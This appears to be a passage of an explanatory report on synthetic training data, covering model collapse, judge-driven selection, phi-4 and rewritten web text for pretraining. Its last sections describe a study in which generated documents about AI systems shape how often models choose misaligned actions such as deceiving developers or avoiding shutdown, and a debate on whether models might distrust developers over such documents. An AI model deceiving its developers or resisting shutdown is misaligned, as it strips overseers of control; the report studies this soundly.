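Researchers also disagree about how quickly variety disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the simple model that copies frequencies, the time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by a measure of its variety. Since there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. But Seddik and colleagues count only the examples for one context, and most contexts are rare. If the parcel company has 20 replies a month about parcels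 held at Norwegian customs, $1 - C$ for those replies would halve in about 14 months. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that real models also learn from similar situations, so neither predicts how fast a real assistant would change.

### When a judge selects the outputs

The experiments above train on a model's outputs without selecting among them. In preference tuning, an annotator, a reward model or a program first chooses among the outputs, and this selection changes the effect of repeated rounds of training.

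Suppose a share $p$ of the assistant's answers has some feature. The company samples two answers to each message, a judge picks one, and the next version learns to imitate the winners. If the judge picks the answer with the feature a share $w$ of the time when only one of the two has it, the next version's share is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

The first term covers pairs where both answers have the feature, and the second covers pairs where only one does. The values in the table are for unlimited data, so sampling error causes none of the change.

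| Round | Correct answers ($w = 75\%$) | Answers that promise a date ($w = 60\%$) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 63% | 12% |
| 2 | 74% | 14% |
| 5 | 95% | 22% |
| 10 | over 99% | 43% |

Selection that favours correct answers improves the assistant, even though it learns only from its own outputs. But selection amplifies the judge's errors in the same way. After one round, the judge's slight preference for answers that promise a date has raised their share by 2 points, which a test with 600 answers could easily miss. After ten rounds, they make up nearly half of all answers.

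The first column could also describe a choice between two equally good replies. If the judge prefers one of them 75% of the time, the effective number of replies falls from 2 to 1.1 in five rounds. Human annotators who prefer familiar text would have the same effect. Selection can therefore reduce variety while raising quality.

This arithmetic is much simpler than real training, but more formal work supports its main point. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining on curated outputs optimises people's preferences. This helps users only to the extent that the people or models selecting the outputs prefer what users need.

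*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports experiments in which a reasonably good selector prevented collapse. The selector could sometimes be the model itself. When Llama 2 chose among its own outputs, training on its choices produced a better model than the original. But a model trained on a mathematics task didn't improve when it selected its own answers with beam search. Self-selection probably helps only when a model can recognise good answers more reliably than it can write them.

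Even a perfect check can skew the mix of topics in the training data. Suppose the company generates 1,000 answers about opening hours and 1,000 about customs. The assistant gets 90% of the first group right and 20% of the second. After a program deletes every wrong answer, customs questions make up 200 of the remaining 1,100 answers, or 18% instead of 50%. In later rounds, the assistant would get less and less practice on the questions it answers badly. The company can avoid this by sampling more answers to customs questions until it has enough correct ones, or by asking staff to write them.

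In experiments with repeated rounds of selection, models improve at first. Kim and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO on a model's own best-scoring answers, and each brought a small gain, but two rounds are too few to show whether the gains last. *Spend Wisely* (2025) followed models for longer on mathematics problems, also using a reward model to filter their answers. Performance rose and then fell, despite the filtering, when every round used the same amount of data. It rose more smoothly and mostly kept rising when the amount grew each round, although some models declined after very extensive training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought shrinking gains and eventually losses.

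Growing datasets may help partly by reducing sampling error. In the normal-distribution example, if $n$ starts at 100 and doubles every round, the total expected loss of variance never exceeds about 2%. But the tenth round alone would need 51,200 samples. Larger datasets wouldn't correct a biased judge, since the figures in the table above are already for unlimited data.

Keeping the original staff replies in every training round is much cheaper for the parcel company than doubling its data. The company should also record who or what wrote each answer when it is written. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), none of the earlier studies of collapse provides a procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic data. The record should identify replies that the assistant drafted and an employee approved, because they aren't independent evidence of how staff would have answered.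 After each round, the company can test the assistant on the same set of unusual messages, because an average over ordinary messages would hardly change if the assistant could no longer help with Norwegian customs. The reference answers for this test should be ones that staff wrote before the first release.

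## Web text or generated text for pretraining

The parcel company is unlikely to pretrain its own model, but it has to choose a base model that someone else has pretrained. That choice matters because preference tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data contained almost nothing about Norwegian customs, a few hundred preference pairs may teach the model to flag that gap, but they are a poor way to teach it the rules.

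For example, Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, very rarely gets the right answer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes using SFT and DPO to make the model decline such questions instead of guessing. This gave users fewer invented answers but did not teach the model the missing facts.

### What the web offers

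Web text covers a wide range of subjects and styles, including angry and misspelt writing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the word frequencies of a web crawl and several kinds of generated text with those of its test texts. The crawl had the widest vocabulary and was closest to the test texts, but it didn't produce the best models, so breadth alone isn't enough to make training data better.

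Human-written web text is also not very realistic training data for an assistant, because little of it is conversational. For *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, which sells data curation, had GPT-4o classify 10,000 samples of web text, and less than 2.7% were conversational. Increasing the share of natural conversational text from about 4% to 20% raised a small model's average benchmark score only slightly, from 43.2% to 44.0%, and increasing it to 50% added another 0.1 points. Those benchmarks don't test conversation, though, so the benefit for an assistant may be larger.

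Much of the web is also of little use for training. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on pages from FineWeb, a large public web dataset. The model trained on pages that a classifier rated highly educational averaged 11.8 on 12 benchmarks, while the one trained on low-rated pages averaged 8.8.

The supply of good web pages is limited, although repeating them does little harm at first. In one of DatologyAI's tests, a model that read the same 10 billion tokens twice scored 45.5%, compared with 46.2% for a model that read 20 billion different tokens. Large models train on trillions of tokens, and further repetition helps less and less.

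Copyright is another objection to web text. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it alone. They did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar training budgets. Open text can therefore support a competent small model, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the experiment doesn't show that open text would be enough for a leading model today. Having a model rewrite copyrighted pages doesn't clearly solve the copyright problem, because the new text takes its content from the original.

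### Microsoft's phi models

The best-known case for generated text comes from Microsoft's phi series. Its early models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and trained on a mixture of textbook-like generated text and web pages. According to *BeyondWeb*, they outperformed models up to ten times their size.

Abdin and colleagues argue that generated text is easier to learn from. A person's solution to a maths problem may begin with the final answer, because the author went back and edited it. A model that learns to predict one token at a time must then produce the answer before the reasoning. Generated solutions avoid this, since a model wrote each token from the ones before it. Developers can also generate text in chat format, which is useful because a pretrained model may treat a fact that appears only in forum posts as unlikely to come up in a conversation with an assistant.

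The team also trained 13-billion-parameter models on data that contained no original web pages. The table shows the difference in points between their scores and those of phi-3-medium, an earlier model of similar size trained on both web and synthetic text. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Training data | MATH | HumanEval | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
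| Synthetic text only | +4.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic text, half rewritten web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | +0.3 | −7.7 |

The models became better at maths and programming but worse at recalling facts. The synthetic text included sources that phi-3 never had, so some of the gains may come from newer material.

In shorter runs, the team combined synthetic text with either original or rewritten web pages. Using the original pages raised TriviaQA scores by 10.6 points and lowered MATH scores by 1.9 points compared with the rewritten ones. The original pages contained about 1.3 trillion distinct tokens and the rewritten ones 290 billion, so the higher TriviaQA scores may come from greater coverage. The final model's training mixture was 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten pages and 15% original pages, with the rest made up of code, books, academic papers and similar material.

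Even the synthetic text depended on human writing, because the team generated it from real passages and questions. They found that small errors in this source material could badly damage the generated text, and that real questions worked much better than synthetic ones.

A common criticism of such models is that they do well on tests but are less useful in general. Phi-4's maths results seem genuine, since it outscored much larger models on competition problems published after the team collected its training data. But Abdin and colleagues admit several weaknesses that would matter to the parcel company. Phi-4 makes up biographies of people it has no information about, has trouble following strict formatting instructions and sometimes gives long answers to simple questions. They also tuned it mainly for single questions, not conversations.

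Phi-4 scored 63.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, while a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scored 78.7%. Phi-4's developers attribute the weakness partly to their focus on generating reasoning and question-answering data instead of instructions. If so, the problem is their choice of synthetic data, and better-targeted synthetic data might fix it.

Preference tuning didn't fix the model's weakness in following instructions. Over two rounds of DPO, its IFEval score fell from 66.2% to 63.0%, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 56.7% to 75.4%. Preference leakage may have contributed to the rise, because GPT-4o labelled the pairs for the second round and a GPT-4 model judged Arena-Hard.

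### Rewriting pages or writing from scratch

A developer can give a model a topic and ask it to write a textbook chapter, or give it a web page and ask it to present the same information differently. When a model writes from scratch, it supplies the facts, so gaps and mistakes in its knowledge end up in the text. A model that rewrites a page takes most of the facts from the page, so it needs much less knowledge of its own.

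Rewriting web text also achieves much of the same benefit. DatologyAI compared Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks, stories and blog posts, with web pages summarised by an 8-billion-parameter model, mixing each with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model trained on Cosmopedia scored 47.1%, the one trained on summaries 46.7%, and the one trained on web text alone 45.5%. Much of Cosmopedia's advantage therefore seems to come from packing more information into each token.

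Rewriting has since become common. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rewriting.

In *BeyondWeb*, the company's own rewritten text beat every alternative it was tested against. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture containing this text averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for a model of the same size trained with NVIDIA's rewritten text and 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. The model trained on the company's mixture matched the final RedPajama score after 23.2 billion tokens instead of 180 billion, and the company bases its claim of "7.7× faster" training on this difference.

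DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result, and RedPajama is a weak baseline. The company rewrote pages it had already selected for quality, so the figure combines the benefits of selection and rewriting. In smaller tests against selected web text, its data still scored about 4 points higher (50.4% to 46.2%). Rewriting probably helps, but by less than the headline figure.

Studies differ on the minimum useful size of a rewriter, but none of the three described here found much benefit from a very large one. DatologyAI found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced only slightly better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one. Niklaus and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was a better rewriter than a smaller one, but that a 70-billion-parameter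 model was no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Generating text with a smaller model takes considerably less GPU time. Niklaus and colleagues used a small model to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours, while an earlier project needed roughly 352,000 GPU hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### How much generated text to use

Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters to find out how much generated text to mix with web text. They had Mistral 7B rewrite crawled web pages as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, and also write textbooks from scratch. They measured loss on held-out English text from 15 sources. The table shows the results for models with 1 billion parameters.

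| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No clear improvement |
| One third rewritten pages | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for large datasets |
| Two thirds rewritten pages | About as good as one third |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |

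A fivefold or tenfold speed-up sounds larger than the improvement in the model. Kang and colleagues describe the loss after training on $D$ tokens as

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ depend on the type of data. Suppose $E$ is 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.3 and a model trained on web text has a loss of 2.2. Ten times as much web text would reduce the loss to 2.1. A mixture that reaches 2.1 with the original amount of text therefore counts as ten times faster, even though perplexity has fallen only from 9.0 to 8.2. The savings in training are real, but users might not notice the difference. The figure also leaves out the cost of rewriting the pages.

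In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedic rewrites was consistently about 30%. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in smaller runs and rose in larger ones.

Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with much more generated text, 60% to 80% of the total. One likely reason is that they used a different measure. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary text, which favours models trained on ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, most of which ask questions, and used a model to rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials and FAQs. The best share depends on what the developer wants the base model to do.

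Both studies found that a mixture of web and generated text beat generated text alone. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of model collapse after one round of training on rewritten pages, but they did see losses that resembled it when they trained on generated textbooks. They also estimate that larger models tolerate generated text less well, though they extrapolated this from small models.

How developers arrange generated text may matter too. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, grouped related web pages, planned a table of contents and generated whole books from them. Models trained on these books scored 1.17 points higher than models trained on separate rewrites of pages from the same pool. This suggests that textbooks may have done poorly in earlier studies partly because of how they were made.

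### What rewriting leaves out

An angry forum post might say "still nothing?? depot says its not theirs, 3rd time this month". A model could rewrite it as a useful tutorial paragraph on what to do when a depot denies having a parcel. The rewrite would keep the information, but the base model would no longer train on an example of how an annoyed customer writes.

Rewriting often removes such material. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German language model, Qwen3 8B rewrote pages of low educational quality as textbooks or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on better original pages. But the text shrank from 83.9 to 73.3 billion tokens, and the report suggests the rewriting dropped repetitive and colloquial passages. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web pages averaged 1,243 tokens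 and their encyclopedia-style rewrites 708, although a limit on the length of each rewrite may explain some of the difference.

Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained with their rewritten text did better on factual questions and reading comprehension but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Training without any original web pages made the common-sense scores even worse.

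Some of the gains may also come from practice with the format of the tests. Rewriting pages as tables, each with a question about the table and an answer, raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points. Niklaus and colleagues themselves distinguish the general quality of training data from its resemblance to a benchmark.

It isn't clear how many of these differences would remain after preference tuning, because Kang and colleagues, Niklaus and colleagues and DatologyAI all tested base models. Abdin and colleagues report that post-training largely closed the gap between phi-4's final mixture and mixtures with more synthetic text. This is somewhat reassuring for the parcel company, which could also train its assistant on real messages later. But benchmark scores can't show whether such training fully makes up for what the base model missed in pretraining.

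### Whether cleaner text is always better

Models trained on text from SmolLM2 1.7B, Niklaus and colleagues' best rewriting model, outperformed those trained on text from Qwen3 1.7B, even though SmolLM2 followed the requested format less reliably. They checked 1,000 maths problems from each rewriting model. Every Qwen output had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But Qwen's outputs were much more alike, with 115 starting with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. In this case, variety seems to have mattered more than following the format. SmolLM2 had also learned to rewrite text during its own fine-tuning, which may have helped.

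Removing offensive text can also have a drawback. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models pretrained with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxic content, and their internal representation of toxicity was easier to separate from other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. A clearer internal representation may let those methods suppress toxicity with less effect on anything else.

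However, too much toxic text could make toxicity harder to control again. The experiments also covered only toxicity, so they don't show that false or dishonest text would help too. The parcel company's assistant has to recognise abuse from customers without repeating it, and a base model trained without any may be a bad starting point. Developers who remove toxic text before pretraining should compare models trained with and without it after fine-tuning, because the difference may have reversed by then.

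### Generated documents about AI

Developers can also use generated text to influence how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its pretraining data. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model trained on this text might imitate those systems when it later acts as an AI assistant.

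Researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text, and another used web text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either well or badly. These documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and stories.

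The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The harmful, or "misaligned", action might be deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers wrote documents about the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the rest. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with related documents | Held-back scenarios |
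|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The effect carried over to the held-back scenarios and persisted after SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the tuned model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time after ordinary pretraining and 9% after pretraining with the good examples. Adding the generated documents only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them generated, achieved most of the benefit.

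DPO had less chance to change this behaviour than these figures suggest, because the safety data for SFT and DPO mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. Preference pairs about deception might have worked as well as the documents, at a much lower cost. The test also only has the model choose between two written options, which, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show what it would do when it can act.

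Surprisingly, after SFT and DPO, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with toxic text, early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove later.

The good examples reduced capability by an amount the researchers call minimal. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they were added only near the end. The drop was larger on some benchmarks. With documents throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA. IFEval was unchanged at 62%. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be chance, but a developer shouldn't assume that the documents have no effect on capability.

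### Whether a model could discount them

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a self-described speculative post, argues that alignment pretraining may fail with more capable models. Such models are good at inferring where a text came from, and nothing else in their training data refers to the events in the generated documents. A model might therefore learn to treat the documents as fabricated, much as an assistant might learn to recognise simulated customers. The author worries more that the model could then adopt the role of an AI that distrusts its developers because they tried to mislead it, and would prefer honest material, such as a written statement of the principles a model should follow.

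People who replied to the post objected that developers could tell the model that the documents are synthetic and explain why they wrote them. They also argued that the model would have to recognise the documents during pretraining, when it has little understanding of its own situation, or remember them in detail later. By then it would have read many kinds of generated text and would have no obvious reason to object to these documents in particular.

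One reply also cited a 2025 study by Slocum and others, which found that a model learned new claims from generated documents about equally well whether or not the source seemed reliable. The post's author answered that the study used about 20 million tokens, far fewer than Tice and colleagues did. The study also found that claims contradicting basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

So far the evidence favours the replies, at least on whether current models discount generated documents. There is little evidence about distrust. Neither side cites a direct experiment on it, and the author agrees that the case is weak. Tice and colleagues' models are too small to settle the matter. A better test would pretrain more capable models on the same documents, with and without a label marking them as synthetic, and compare how the models behave after preference tuning.
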